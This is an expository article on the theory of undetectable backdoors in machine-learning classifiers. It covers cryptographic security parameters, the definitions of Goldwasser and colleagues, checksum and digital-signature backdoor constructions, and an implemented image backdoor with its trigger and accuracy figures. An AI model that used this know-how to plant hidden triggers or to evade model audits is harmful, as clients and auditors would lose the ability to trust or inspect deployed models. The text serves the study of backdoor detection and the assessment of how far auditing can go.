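# Undetectable backdoors and backdoor detection: what the theorems take as their security parameter

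## Security parameters, negligible advantage and model backdoors

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a hidden mechanism that lets anyone who holds a certain secret change the model's output on inputs of their choice, but the model behaves normally on ordinary inputs. Security researchers have long known how to plant backdoors, often by corrupting the training data, and have built tools to look for them. More recently, some theorems have shown that a trainer can hide a backdoor in particular kinds of model so well that no feasible test finds it, and others have described triggers that a tester can catch. All of these theorems hold as some quantity grows, so anyone judging a finished model of fixed size needs to know what that quantity is and how large it is in practice.

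Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, illustrate the problem with a bank that pays an outside company, which they name Snoogle, to train a loan classifier. The classifier takes a customer's name, age, income, address and requested amount, and approves or refuses the loan. The bank tests it on applications that Snoogle never saw, and the accuracy is as promised. But Snoogle has kept a secret way to flip any decision, so it can get a refused loan approved by changing a few of the least significant bits of the requested amount. Snoogle can then sell a "profile-cleaning" service to people the bank would have turned down.

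The accuracy test would almost certainly miss the backdoor, because altered applications almost never occur by chance. Suppose one natural application in 2^40, or about a trillion, contained a trigger. A test on a million applications would have about a one in a million chance of including one. This calculation is illustrative, as are all those below without a named source. The bank needs a different test, but Goldwasser and colleagues argue that none will work. They write that under standard cryptographic assumptions, "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible".

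"Impossible" has a technical meaning here that cryptographers developed for encryption. Applying it to backdoors takes some care because the roles are reversed. In encryption, an honest person hides a message and an attacker tries to read it. With the loan classifier, Snoogle hides the backdoor, and the bank's auditor takes the attacker's role by trying to detect it. A backdoor is "secure" if the auditor fails to find it.

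### The security parameter

Katz and Lindell's textbook *Introduction to Modern Cryptography* describes two attacks that work against any encryption scheme whose key is much shorter than the messages it protects. An attacker with enough time can try every key, and one with very little time can guess a single key, with a tiny but nonzero chance of being right. Such schemes therefore can't be perfectly secure, so cryptographers settle for a weaker guarantee, that an attacker with limited computation succeeds only with very small probability. Making this guarantee precise requires definitions of "limited" and "very small".

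The asymptotic approach supplies both through a whole number n, the security parameter. It replaces the single scheme with an infinite family of schemes, one for each n, and treats the key length, the attacker's running time and the attacker's chance of success as functions of n. Boneh and Shoup (2017), in *A Graduate Course in Applied Cryptography*, liken n to a dial. Turning it up makes the scheme harder to break, but also makes the keys longer and the scheme slower.

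For backdoors, the family consists of training procedures. Goldwasser and colleagues write Train(1^n) for the honest procedure, which returns a classifier h_n, and they give the backdooring procedure the same form. Formally, n is only an index for the family, though they find it natural to read it as the number of training examples or the "dimension" of the learning problem. In their construction from digital signatures, n also sets the size of the signature keys. These readings differ a good deal in practice, because Snoogle can choose a longer key at will, but the bank mostly decides how many fields a loan application has.

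The notation 1^n means a string of n ones. Computer scientists measure an algorithm's running time against the length of its input, and the number 4,096 is only 13 digits long in binary. An algorithm that had to finish in time polynomial in 13 could not read a model with 4,096 inputs. Writing n as n ones makes the input n digits long, so "polynomial in the length of the input" means "polynomial in n".

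An algorithm is efficient if, for some polynomial p, it always stops within p(n) steps. Because it may also toss coins, the full term is probabilistic polynomial time. This is a good dividing line for large n, and conveniently, an efficient algorithm that calls another efficient algorithm is still efficient. At a fixed n, however, the definition can mislead in both directions. An algorithm taking n^100 steps is polynomial but needs about 10^145 steps at n = 28, while one taking 2^(n/1000) steps is exponential but needs only about 17 at n = 4,096. Boneh and Shoup warn that such definitions capture the intuitive idea "only very crudely". Their rough ceiling for a determined and wealthy attacker is 10,000 computers running for ten years, which is about 2^73 cycles at four billion cycles a second.

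### Distinguishing advantage

Now the auditor's side. Someone draws a model either from the honest procedure or from the backdooring one and hands it to a tester, an algorithm that either flags the model or passes it. The tester's distinguishing advantage is

|Pr[flag, when the model is backdoored] − Pr[flag, when the model is clean]|.

The advantage is the absolute value of the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. A test that flags 62% of backdoored models and 60% of clean ones has an advantage of 0.02. A test that flags every model has an advantage of zero, even though it catches every backdoor. The definition uses the absolute value because a test that flags clean models more often than backdoored ones is just as informative once the auditor reverses its verdicts.

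An equivalent measure is the probability that the tester's verdict is right when a fair coin decides whether the model is backdoored or clean. This probability is half the true-positive rate plus half of one minus the false-positive rate, which simplifies to 1/2 plus half the advantage. An advantage of 0.02 thus means being right 51% of the time. Boneh and Shoup state the same identity for security games in general. Because the game assumes equal odds, what an auditor should believe after a test when backdoors are rare is a separate calculation.

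Two families of models are computationally indistinguishable if every probabilistic polynomial-time tester has negligible advantage. A function f is negligible if, for every polynomial p, there is a threshold N such that f(n) < 1/p(n) for all n above N. Cryptographers abbreviate this as f(n) ≤ n^(-ω(1)), where ω(1) stands for any quantity that eventually exceeds every constant as n grows.

The definition is chosen so that an attack with a negligible probability of success still has only a negligible chance when repeated polynomially many times, which means nobody has to keep track of how often the attacker tries. Again, this is a fact about large n, and at a fixed n the number of attempts can matter. If one attempt works with probability 2^(-23), the chance that at least one of about a million (2^20) attempts works can be as high as 1/8.

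The threshold N is a problem for anyone applying the definition to a particular model. It may depend on the polynomial and on the tester, and the definition puts no limit on it. Katz and Lindell point out that there is no guarantee below N. They give the example of a scheme that is secure by the definition but that an attacker can break in n^3 minutes with probability 2^40 · 2^(-n). At n = 40 the attack takes about six weeks and is certain to succeed. At n = 50 it takes three months and works about one time in a thousand. At n = 500 it takes more than 200 years and succeeds with probability 2^(-460). Only the last of these values would satisfy a careful user, although the scheme and the theorem are the same for all three.

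### Proof by reduction

Nobody can check every efficient tester individually, because there are infinitely many and most have not been invented yet. A proof by reduction instead assumes that a successful tester exists and uses it to build an algorithm that solves a problem believed to be hard. If the problem is in fact hard, no such tester exists.

Katz and Lindell work through a small case. Take an encryption scheme for which no efficient attacker can tell an encryption of one message from an encryption of another. The claim is that no efficient attacker can do noticeably better than guessing at, say, the seventh bit of a random encrypted message. Suppose that some algorithm A can. Build a second algorithm B as follows:

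1. B picks a random message whose seventh bit is 0 and another whose seventh bit is 1, and submits both.
2. B receives an encryption of one of the two, without knowing which.
3. B hands this encryption to A, and A returns a guess at the seventh bit.
4. B answers "the first message" if A's guess was 0 and "the second" if it was 1.

B is right exactly when A is, so B tells encryptions apart. By assumption, no efficient algorithm can do that, so A does not exist.

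The backdoor theorems are reductions of this form, with an auditor's test in place of A. For the two constructions meant to survive an auditor who reads every weight, Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that existing detection methods must fail unless they also solve one of two well-known problems. One is to find short vectors in a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. The other, planted clique, is to find a fully connected cluster hidden in a random network. No one has proved either problem hard, but both are believed to be hard because many people have looked for an efficient method and no one has found one. A reduction therefore yields a conditional statement, which is only as reliable as the assumption that the problem is hard at the size in question.

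The guarantee also depends on how much advantage the reduction loses in turning A into B. In the example it loses none, since B succeeds exactly as often as A. Another reduction might turn a tester with advantage ε into a problem-solver with advantage only ε/n^5. This loss doesn't matter asymptotically, because n^5 is a polynomial, but at n = 4,096 it is a factor of 2^60. Even if no feasible algorithm could solve the underlying problem with advantage above 2^(-80), the theorem would bound the auditor's advantage only by 2^(-20). If the limit for the underlying problem were 2^(-60) instead, the theorem would give no bound on the auditor's advantage at all.

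### Concrete security

The alternative, the concrete approach, does not use limits. As Katz and Lindell present it, a scheme is (t, ε)-secure if no attacker running for time t breaks it with probability above ε. Both t and ε are specific numbers, for example t = 2^80 processor cycles and ε = 2^(-60).

Cryptographers usually assume that no attack on a good cipher with an n-bit key is better than trying keys, so an attacker who runs for time t succeeds with probability about t/2^n. Practitioners call this n "bits of security", meaning that the attacker must spend about 2^n steps or accept a proportionally smaller chance of success. Katz and Lindell estimate that at 60 bits a desktop computer would need about nine years, and the fastest supercomputer when they were writing about a minute. At 80 bits the same supercomputer would need two years, and a machine a hundred times as fast would need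 a week. A common recommendation is 128 bits, which requires 2^48 times as much work as 80 bits.

Bellare and his co-authors did much to bring concrete security into cryptographic theory. *A Concrete Security Treatment of Symmetric Encryption* (Bellare, Desai and colleagues, 2000) criticizes theorists who ask only whether a reduction is polynomial, comparing this to asking only whether a problem has a polynomial algorithm and not which algorithm is fastest. With a loose reduction, users must either choose a larger security parameter, which slows the scheme, or accept less security. The paper also counts the attacker's queries and running time separately, because getting real samples from a system is usually harder than computing on one's own machine. The bank's auditor is in a similar position if Snoogle hosts the classifier and charges for each query.

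One of their results shows what a concrete bound looks like. Cipher block chaining is a standard way to encrypt long messages with a cipher that handles l bits at a time. If ε' is the best advantage anyone can get against the cipher itself, then an attacker who sees m blocks of encrypted text has an advantage of at most

2ε' + (m² − m)/2^l.

The DES cipher has l = 64, so after 2^32 blocks, about 34 gigabytes, the second term is practically 1 and the bound no longer guarantees security, however good the cipher. With l = 128 and the same number of blocks, the second term is 2^(-64). Bellare and colleagues also give attacks that match the bound up to a constant, so the loss of security at l = 64 is not due to a loose proof.

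Concrete claims have problems too, and Katz and Lindell list some: a bound for five years of computing has to specify the hardware, may or may not allow for faster machines, and leaves open what happens in year ten. Even so, the field has moved toward them. Rogaway, in *Practice-Oriented Provable Security and the Social Construction of Cryptography*, recalls that cryptographers used to associate provable security with asymptotic analysis and inefficient proof-of-concept designs, and he regards that association as outdated. Goldwasser and colleagues define undetectability in the older, asymptotic way.

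### Four error functions at fixed sizes

How much this matters depends on the function that bounds the advantage. The table evaluates four candidate functions at three sizes. A standard image of a handwritten digit is 28 pixels on a side, and 512 and 4,096 are common widths for the internal vectors of neural networks.

| Bound on the advantage | Negligible? | n = 28 | n = 512 | n = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
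| 2^(-n) | yes | 2^(-28) ≈ 4 × 10^(-9) | 2^(-512) ≈ 7 × 10^(-155) | 2^(-4096) ≈ 10^(-1233) |
| n^(-log2 n) | yes | 2^(-23) ≈ 10^(-7) | 2^(-81) ≈ 4 × 10^(-25) | 2^(-144) ≈ 4 × 10^(-44) |
| n^(-2) | no | 1/784 ≈ 0.001 | 2^(-18) ≈ 4 × 10^(-6) | 2^(-24) ≈ 6 × 10^(-8) |
| 1/log2 n | no | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.083 |

For the second row, n = 2^(log2 n), so n^(-log2 n) equals 2^(−(log2 n)²). The logarithms of 28, 512 and 4,096 are 4.81, 9 and 12, and their squares are 23.1, 81 and 144. The function is negligible because log2 n, the power of n in its denominator, eventually exceeds any constant. The third function is not negligible because 1/n^2 is never below 1/n^3. The last one fails against the polynomial n, and it shrinks so slowly that a tester with that advantage would be right about 54% of the time at n = 4,096.

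Whether a function is negligible does not determine how small it is at a particular n. At n = 4,096, the non-negligible n^(-2) is smaller than the negligible n^(-log2 n) is at n = 28. Boneh and Shoup give 1/n^100 as an example of a function that is not negligible, yet it stays below 2^(-n) from n = 2 until n is nearly 1,000. An auditor limited to an advantage of 1/n^100 could do nothing with it at n = 512, although by the definition such a backdoor would not count as undetectable.

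The opposite failure, a negligible bound that is useless at practical sizes, is worse. Let f(n) equal 1 for every n up to 10^9, and 2^(-n) after that. This f is negligible because it eventually falls below the inverse of any polynomial and stays there. If f bounds the auditor's advantage, the theorem is true and the backdoor is undetectable in the asymptotic sense. Yet for every n up to a billion the bound is 1, so a perfect detector could exist. No model in use has a billion-dimensional input or a backdoor key a billion bits long. Some do have more than a billion parameters or training examples, but a theorem indexed by those has the same problem if the switch comes at 10^20 instead.

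Functions like f are artificial, and it would be unfair to assume that every asymptotic theorem involves one. Katz and Lindell observe that an asymptotic claim can generally be turned into a concrete bound at any n the user chooses. The proof usually contains what is needed, because a reduction is an explicit algorithm whose running time and success rate can be calculated. For a backdoor theorem, that means writing down the loss in the reduction and estimating how many operations it would take to solve the underlying hard problem at the n of the model under audit.

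## What it means for a backdoor to be undetectable

Finding the n of a model under audit requires knowing where n enters the definition of an undetectable backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues build that definition in two steps. They first define what a backdoor lets the key holder do, then what it takes to hide one.

### The pair (Backdoor, Activate)

The definition covers classifiers that take a list of d numbers and answer −1 or 1, such as "refuse" or "approve". It uses a distance between inputs, written ‖·‖_b, a limit γ on that distance, and a set S of inputs on which the backdoor has to work. A γ-backdoor is then a pair of efficient algorithms:

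- Backdoor(1^n) draws labelled examples from the data distribution D and returns a classifier h̃_n together with a backdoor key bk.
- Activate(x; bk) takes an input x and returns a changed input x′ with ‖x − x′‖_b ≤ γ.

For every n and every x in S, the classifier must give the two inputs opposite labels, so h̃_n(x′) = −h̃_n(x).

In the loan example, Backdoor is Snoogle's training run and Activate is its profile-cleaning service. Goldwasser and colleagues give a second version for models that return a number between −1 and 1, in which the key holder also picks a target of −1 or 1 and the model's output on x′ must be within a tolerance β of that target. In both versions the key can include a full copy of the model, so Activate can use the model to compute the change to the input.

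"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" introduces γ, the limit on how far Activate may move an input, as a constant, but in the paper's construction from digital signatures, γ is √(n+1) in Euclidean distance. In that construction, Activate writes an n-bit signature into the input, so a longer signature can mean a larger change. If a customer changes too much of a loan application, a clerk will notice.

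The conditions so far don't require the backdoor to be secret. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) describes a crude backdoor that would qualify. The trainer adds a check that compares the least significant bits of the input with a stored password, which anyone who reads the code can find. If they match, the model returns whatever label the customer has encoded next to the password in the input. Otherwise it behaves normally.

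### Indistinguishable from an honest model

The second step introduces the honest procedure Train(1^n), which also draws its examples from D. The distributions of the models h_n that Train returns, one for each n, form an infinite sequence called an ensemble. The distributions of the models h̃_n that Backdoor returns, with the key withheld, form a second ensemble. Goldwasser and colleagues call the backdoor undetectable with respect to Train if the two ensembles are computationally indistinguishable for every data distribution D, meaning that every efficient tester has negligible advantage. The two probabilities that define this advantage are taken over all the randomness: the training examples, the initial weights, the key and the tester's own coin tosses.

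A backdoored model must therefore be about as accurate as an honest one. Suppose honest models get 3% of loan applications wrong and backdoored ones get 4% wrong. A tester who flags any model with more than 350 errors on 10,000 labelled applications would have an advantage of about 0.99. Triggers have to be so rare in D that they don't measurably change the error rate.

### Three levels of access

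Goldwasser and colleagues distinguish kinds of undetectability by what the tester may look at. White-box undetectability holds against efficient testers who receive a complete description of the model, including all its weights and connections, while black-box undetectability holds against those who can only submit inputs and read the answers. In both cases the tester's advantage must be negligible.

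White-box undetectability implies black-box undetectability, because a tester with the weights can compute the answer to any query. The converse fails, as the password model shows. Let the password be n random bits, and suppose honest models never contain such a check. A tester who makes q queries finds the password with probability at most q/2^n, or 2^(-88) for 128 bits and 2^40 queries. A tester who reads the code sees the check, so their advantage is 1.

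The weakest notion, statistic-access undetectability, is for testers who see only averages, such as the model's expected loss. It comes with a set Q of permitted statistics and a number ε. Each statistic q in Q takes the model's answer and the correct label and returns a number, and the requirement is that for all n,

|E[q(h_n(X), Y)] − E[q(h̃_n(X), Y)]| ≤ ε,

where E averages over inputs X and labels Y from D. If q is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the average is the error rate. Since q depends only on the answer and the label, it cannot pick out applications with, say, an odd number of pounds in the requested amount. Goldwasser and colleagues include this notion for completeness and aim their constructions at the other two.

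The ε here stays fixed as n grows. With ε = 0.01, the models with error rates of 3% and 4% count as undetectable under this statistic, even though they can be told apart almost perfectly using 10,000 labelled applications. The advantage of a fixed ε over a negligible error is that it bounds the gap at every n, including the n of the bank's classifier, where a negligible function may still equal 1.

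### What n stands for

Goldwasser and colleagues use n for two purposes. One is to index trained classifiers by the size of the learning problem. In PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, for example, the trainer chooses a target accuracy and an acceptable probability of failure. These choices and the VC dimension of the model class, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way, determine how many training examples are enough. That number, which is unrelated to secrecy, can serve as n.

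When it turns to backdoors, "Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" also uses n to measure security, and it adds that in practice the dimension of the inputs, or at least their length in bits, has to be larger than n. In the password model, for example, a 128-bit password needs 128 bits of input. The bank's form has five fields, so its dimension as a list of numbers is five, which is far too small to be a useful security parameter. Stored as text and binary numbers, the form may take several hundred bits, but most of those bits encode the customer's name and address, which Snoogle can't change freely.

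The definition lets the designer of a construction choose n. In the signature-based backdoor, n is the length of a signature in bits, and the input must have more than n + 1 bits. In the backdoor for random Fourier features, a method that trains only the last layer of a network on top of random cosine functions, the index combines the input dimension d, an accuracy target ε and a failure probability δ. The training algorithm receives these as d ones, then 1/ε zeros, then log(1/δ) ones, and the theorem assumes that d, 1/ε and log(1/δ) are polynomially related. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) uses two indices, the input dimension n and the width m of the first layer's output.

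A function that is negligible in √d is also negligible in d, so the choice between them matters little asymptotically, but it can matter a great deal at a fixed size. An image of 28 by 28 pixels has input dimension d = 784. A bound of 2^(-d) on the auditor's advantage is then about 10^(-236), while a bound of 2^(-√d) is 2^(-28), or about 4 × 10^(-9). Both bounds are negligible in d, so an auditor who knows only that a theorem guarantees "negligible advantage in d" can't tell which one applies, or whether a much weaker one does.

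### The choice of baseline

A backdoor is undetectable only with respect to a particular Train, and the formal definition allows Train to be any efficient training algorithm. The definition is therefore trivially satisfied if Train runs Backdoor and discards the key. The two ensembles are then identical, so every tester has an advantage of exactly zero. Even the password model becomes white-box undetectable, because honest models now contain passwords too. Goldwasser and colleagues rule this out informally by asking for a "natural" training algorithm, so whether a backdoor counts as undetectable depends partly on which algorithms count as natural.

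Kalavasis and colleagues' result is a serious case of this. Their honest trainer trains a network by any method, then applies indistinguishability obfuscation, a compiler that makes any two equal-sized programs with the same behaviour look alike to efficient observers. They prove that a trainer can plant white-box undetectable backdoors in neural networks generally, relative to that baseline. They justify the baseline by noting that companies have reasons to obfuscate, such as protecting trade secrets and private training data. But if the bank expects an ordinary network and receives an obfuscated one, it can flag every obfuscated network, and the theorem gives Snoogle no protection. Bogdanov and colleagues object that these honest models are contrived and that the obfuscation is far from practical. Goldwasser and colleagues had made a similar complaint about earlier work by Moitra, Mossel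 and Sandon, whose malicious model is an obfuscated program unlike anything a natural training algorithm returns.

The baseline is easiest to state when the honest weights are drawn fresh from a known distribution, as in random Fourier features. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) and *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) both point out that nobody has a description of how a network's weights are distributed after ordinary training.

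### Three hard cases

If the bank specifies the training data, and Train is deterministic or the bank fixes its random seed, then Train has only one possible output at each n. An auditor with the weights can rerun Train and detect any change by comparing the results. Train is efficient by definition, so this comparison is an efficient test, and a white-box undetectable Backdoor would have to return the honest model itself, except with negligible probability. An auditor who can only query the model gains much less from rerunning Train. The theorem of Goldwasser and colleagues about signature-based backdoors holds for every Train, including deterministic ones, and without the key nobody can feasibly find an input on which the honest and backdoored models disagree.

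Goldwasser and colleagues' white-box constructions tamper only with the random numbers used in training, so they don't work if the seed is fixed. The researchers therefore suggest that the client supply the randomness, demand a proof that the trainer sampled it properly, or have several servers, at least one of them honest, generate it jointly. They concede that proving a training run correct takes considerably more work than the run itself. These measures also suit only a client who is buying computing power, since a bank that hires Snoogle for its expertise has no training algorithm of its own to prescribe.

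The definition also has a problem with adversarial examples, because it requires that the key holder be able to flip labels but not that everyone else be unable to. Adversarial examples are inputs altered slightly so that a model misclassifies them, and ordinary models have them without any tampering. Suppose a standard search finds one near every input in S. Snoogle could then train honestly, call the finished model the "key", and let Activate run the search. This would meet both parts of the definition with an advantage of zero, even though Snoogle planted nothing and anyone with the model could do the same.

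Goldwasser and colleagues distinguish their backdoors from natural adversarial examples in two ways. Using a backdoor requires the secret key, and it changes the input less. For inputs of dimension d, the backdoor needs a change of about d^ε, where the designer chooses a small ε, while natural examples need about √d. At d = 784 and ε = 0.1, that is about 2 compared with 28. The √d comes from geometric results showing that a random input very probably lies within a distance of order √d of the classifier's decision boundary. These results put an upper limit on the distance to the nearest adversarial example, but they don't rule out that an efficient search would find a much closer one.

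Bogdanov and colleagues observe that Goldwasser and colleagues never analyse what an attacker can do without the key. They report that for the lattice-based backdoor in random Fourier features, such an attacker can efficiently outperform Snoogle, who holds the key, and they credit Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn with noticing this. If they are right, that backdoor is undetectable but gives Snoogle no special power. A separate property, non-replicability, limits what people learn from seeing triggered inputs. It doesn't rule this problem out, because it compares them with people who have seen none, and those people may already be able to find adversarial examples.

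There are two ways to close the gap. One is to choose a Train that provably returns models without adversarial examples, so that any that turn up must come from the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues stress this case because an undetectable backdoor would then make a model with an adversarial example near every input look just like a robust one. The other is to change the definition. Bogdanov and colleagues study the opposite kind of backdoor, which makes very different inputs produce nearly the same output. They also require that no efficient algorithm without the key can find such pairs of inputs with outputs anywhere near as close. For undetectability, they require only that the distance between the two distributions of models tend to zero, however slowly, but this limits even testers with unlimited computation.

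An auditor with a single finished model faces a third difficulty, because undetectability is a property of two algorithms and their ensembles, and both algorithms can produce the same weights. In random Fourier features, the honest first-layer weights are Gaussian, so Train could have returned any first layer that Backdoor returns, even if the probability is tiny. The model is backdoored because somebody holds a key for it. For any one backdoored model, a program with that model's key written into it is a successful detector. This doesn't contradict the theorems, because the definition fixes the tester before Snoogle draws the model and key. The theorems limit a testing method's average performance over the models that Snoogle might have delivered, and the bank has only one of those models.

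A single model does not determine n either. A classifier with 4,096 binary inputs could be the n = 4,096 member of a family indexed by dimension, or the n = 256 member of a family indexed by signature length whose inputs are much longer than n, depending on which family Snoogle chose. A signature has to fit into the input, so an auditor who can only query the model knows that a signature-based backdoor must have n below 4,096, but not whether n is 256 or 2,048.

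## Key length: backdoors built from digital signatures

In the signature-based backdoor, Snoogle can choose n freely because n is a parameter of the signature scheme, not of the classifier. Goldwasser and colleagues first present a simpler construction that uses a checksum and contains most of the same mechanism.

### The checksum version

A neural network N takes a list of d numbers as input. Snoogle splits the d positions into n groups of nearly equal size and draws a secret string v of n random bits. An input passes the checksum if, in every group i, the number of non-negative entries is odd when v_i = 1 and even when v_i = 0. Snoogle also picks one position, x_out, whose sign encodes the output it wants. The new network N′ computes both N(x) and the checksum, then outputs the sign of x_out if the checksum passes and N(x) otherwise.

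Theorem 5.3 of Goldwasser and colleagues gives this network two properties:

- For any input x, N′(x) = N(x) except with probability at most 2^(-n), taken over the random choice of v.
- Anyone who knows v can efficiently find an x′ with N′(x′) ≠ N′(x) by changing at most n + 1 entries of x, each of which keeps its absolute value.

Each group's parity matches its random bit with probability 1/2, so all n match with probability 2^(-n). To make an input pass, Snoogle first sets the sign of x_out and then flips the sign of one other entry in each group with the wrong parity. About half the groups usually have the right parity already, so a typical trigger changes about n/2 entries.

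Goldwasser and colleagues suggest an n of about 2,048 and want it to be much smaller than d. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers, which can be split into 2,048 groups of 73 or 74. An image of a handwritten digit has only 784 pixels, too few for 2,048 groups, but n = 128 would give groups of about six.

The bound 2^(-n) holds for every n without any unproven assumption. As with the password model, a tester who makes q queries without knowing v hits a trigger with probability at most q/2^n. However, anyone who can inspect the network can read v. Even without the network, someone who knows the grouping can recover v from one triggered input, because v is the list of that input's parities. A customer who knew the grouping and had bought a single cleaned loan application could therefore sell the same service to others.

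### Theorem 5.4

A digital signature scheme lets the holder of a secret key sign messages so that anyone can check the signatures but nobody else can forge them. Gen(1^n) produces a secret signing key sk and a public verification key vk. Sign uses sk to compute a signature σ on a message, and Verify uses vk to accept or reject a message with its signature. The scheme is strongly unforgeable if every efficient attacker who knows vk and can request signatures on messages of their choice has only a negligible chance of producing a valid message-signature pair they haven't already received. Such schemes exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert.

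Theorem 5.4 states that if strongly unforgeable signatures exist, then every training procedure has a backdoor that is black-box undetectable and non-replicable. For the proof, Goldwasser and colleagues split a d-bit input into three parts (w, y, σ). The signature σ takes n bits, y is a single bit, and w is everything else. Given an honest model h, the backdoored model is

h̃(w, y, σ) = (−1)^y if Verify accepts σ as a signature on (w, y), and h(w, y, σ) otherwise.

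The backdoor key is sk. To trigger the backdoor, Activate keeps w, sets y to the desired answer, signs (w, y) with sk, and writes the signature into the last n bits.

The argument for undetectability is a reduction from forging a signature. Suppose a tester A, who can only query the model, tells h̃ from h with advantage ε. The following forger F uses A:

1. F receives a verification key vk, but not the signing key.
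2. F runs Train to obtain an honest model h.
3. F runs A and, for each query (w, y, σ), checks whether Verify accepts.
4. If Verify accepts, F outputs the pair as its forgery and stops. Otherwise F answers the query with h(w, y, σ) and continues.

h and h̃ give the same answers until A submits a valid signature. So ε is at most the probability that A submits one, which is F's probability of success, and the reduction loses no advantage. F uses no sample signatures, and its running time is that of A plus one training run and one verification per query.

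### Non-replicability

The checksum's other flaw was that a triggered input gave the secret away. Goldwasser and colleagues define the absence of this flaw by comparing two attackers. The real attacker receives the backdoored model and can ask Activate for triggered versions of polynomially many inputs, choosing each one after seeing the earlier results. The ideal attacker receives only the model. Each tries to output two inputs within distance γ of each other that the model labels differently. A backdoor is non-replicable if for every efficient real attacker there is an efficient ideal attacker such that

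Pr[real attacker succeeds] − Pr[ideal attacker succeeds] ≤ n^(-ω(1)).

The definition compares the two attackers because the model may have ordinary adversarial examples, which both can find. It also requires that the second input of the pair not be one that Activate supplied, so that the real attacker can't just return a triggered input it was given. Read literally, the classifier version of this rule has a gap, because the attacker can submit x, receive the triggered x′ and output the pair with x′ first. The rule is clearly meant to exclude reused triggered inputs in either position, and the proof works on that reading.

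In the proof, the ideal attacker generates its own signature keys, swaps its verification key into the model and runs the real attacker on the result, using its signing key to answer each request to Activate. If the real attacker's new pair contained a new valid signature, that would be a forgery. So except with negligible probability, the pair exploits some other weakness that the original model also has.

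Non-replicability protects Snoogle's business. The signature covers w, so a customer gains nothing by copying the signature into an application with a different name or income. The customer can still submit the same cleaned application twice.

### What the weights reveal

Verify has to run somewhere inside the model, and Goldwasser and colleagues don't try to hide it. In the simplest design, it is a separate block beside the original network, joined to it by a switch at the output. An auditor who reads the weights can look for such a block and remove it, or keep it and run Verify on incoming applications to catch Snoogle's customers. But the auditor can't produce a new trigger, because vk doesn't help anyone sign. For the same reason, even someone who has read all of h̃ can't feasibly find an input on which it differs from h.

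Goldwasser and colleagues sketch a version that would look more like a trained network, though they could not prove that it is undetectable. In one lattice-based scheme, a signature is valid if it satisfies a set of linear equations in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. A network of depth four can check these equations. Its first layer multiplies every message bit by every signature bit, its second takes linear combinations and applies a sine function to handle the wrapping, its third compares the results with a threshold, and its fourth checks that all the equations hold. The backdoored network would be no deeper than the original if the original already had four layers. The first layer of the check would still be conspicuous, because a 1,000-bit message and a 1,000-bit signature would need a million products.

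### Bits of security and bits of input

Theorem 5.4 is asymptotic, but its proof gives a concrete bound once Snoogle picks a particular signature scheme. Ed25519, a widely used scheme, has 512-bit signatures, and cryptographers usually credit it with about 128 bits of security. With Ed25519, an auditor who runs for 2^73 steps, Boneh and Shoup's upper limit for a wealthy attacker, has an advantage of at most about 2^(-55), because the reduction has no security loss. The signature length should not be used as n in a formula like 2^(-n), because for Ed25519 it is four times the number of bits of security.

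A large quantum computer would break Ed25519, but ML-DSA-44, the standardized form of a lattice-based scheme called Dilithium2, is meant to withstand one. NIST, the US standards agency, places ML-DSA-44 in a security category defined by the computation needed to find two inputs with the same 256-bit hash, about 2^128 hash evaluations. Its signatures are 2,420 bytes (19,360 bits) long, about 38 times the length of Ed25519's.

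The signature and the bit y must fit in the part of the input that Snoogle can change. The table compares the two signature lengths with common image sizes. A signature is least noticeable in the lowest bit of each value, where it changes an 8-bit brightness by at most one level in 255.

| Input | Lowest bits available | All bits | Ed25519 (512 bits) | ML-DSA-44 (19,360 bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
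| 784 pixels, 1 bit each | 784 | 784 | fits, but covers 65% of the image | too long |
| 784 pixels, 8 bits each | 784 | 6,272 | fits in the lowest bits | too long |
| 3,072 values, 8 bits each | 3,072 | 24,576 | fits in the lowest bits | needs seven of every eight bits |
| 150,528 values, 8 bits each | 150,528 | 1,204,224 | fits in 0.3% of the lowest bits | fits in 13% of the lowest bits |

The theorem applies in the first row, since 784 is more than 513, but the trigger would be obvious. Signature bits look random, so about half of the 512 would differ from the pixels they replace, changing about a third of the pixels in a black-and-white digit. The same signature in an 8-bit image would be invisible to the eye.

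The loan application offers less security than any of these images. A signature of s bits gives at most s bits of security, because anyone with the verification key can try all 2^s strings. If Snoogle can change only the requested amount, and the bank stores it as a 32-bit number, about four billion tries are enough to find a trigger. The "few least significant bits" in the original example are therefore too few for this construction. Snoogle would need a form with a longer field that nobody reads closely, such as a scanned document.

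### A working version for images

Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025), in *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, built a signature backdoor for image classifiers. A signature verifier runs beside an ordinary network and replaces the network's output when it finds a valid signature in the low-order bits of the image. They used Ed25519 on CIFAR-10, whose images have 3,072 values each, and both Ed25519 and Dilithium2 on ImageNet images scaled to 150,528 values. They judged a Dilithium2 signature too long for CIFAR-10 images.

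On CIFAR-10, the clean network classified 92.26% of test images correctly. When the images carried signatures in the wrong place, the backdoored model scored 92.29%, the same as the clean network on altered images. With the signatures in the right place, the backdoored model's accuracy fell to 0.80%. On ImageNet, it fell from 80.11% to 1.03%. The attack requires the model to receive the raw image, because adding noise or changing even one relevant pixel disables the trigger.

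This version is weaker than Theorem 5.4 in two ways. One is its slow verifier. Extracting the Dilithium2 message and signature took up to 25.8 times as long as the smallest network took to classify an image. Extraction comes before the check, so clean images should be delayed too. The definition of black-box undetectability covers only the model's answers, so an auditor who also times the model has information that the theorem doesn't account for. Ngo and colleagues expect parallel computation to reduce the delay.

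The other is that the signed message contains only a text of the attacker's choosing and the image's correct label, not the rest of the image. Someone who obtained a triggered image could therefore copy the message and signature into a different picture, and the verifier would accept them. Ngo and colleagues restate the non-replicability theorem for their design, but the theorem's proof relies on a signature that covers everything else in the input.

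### Obfuscating the verifier

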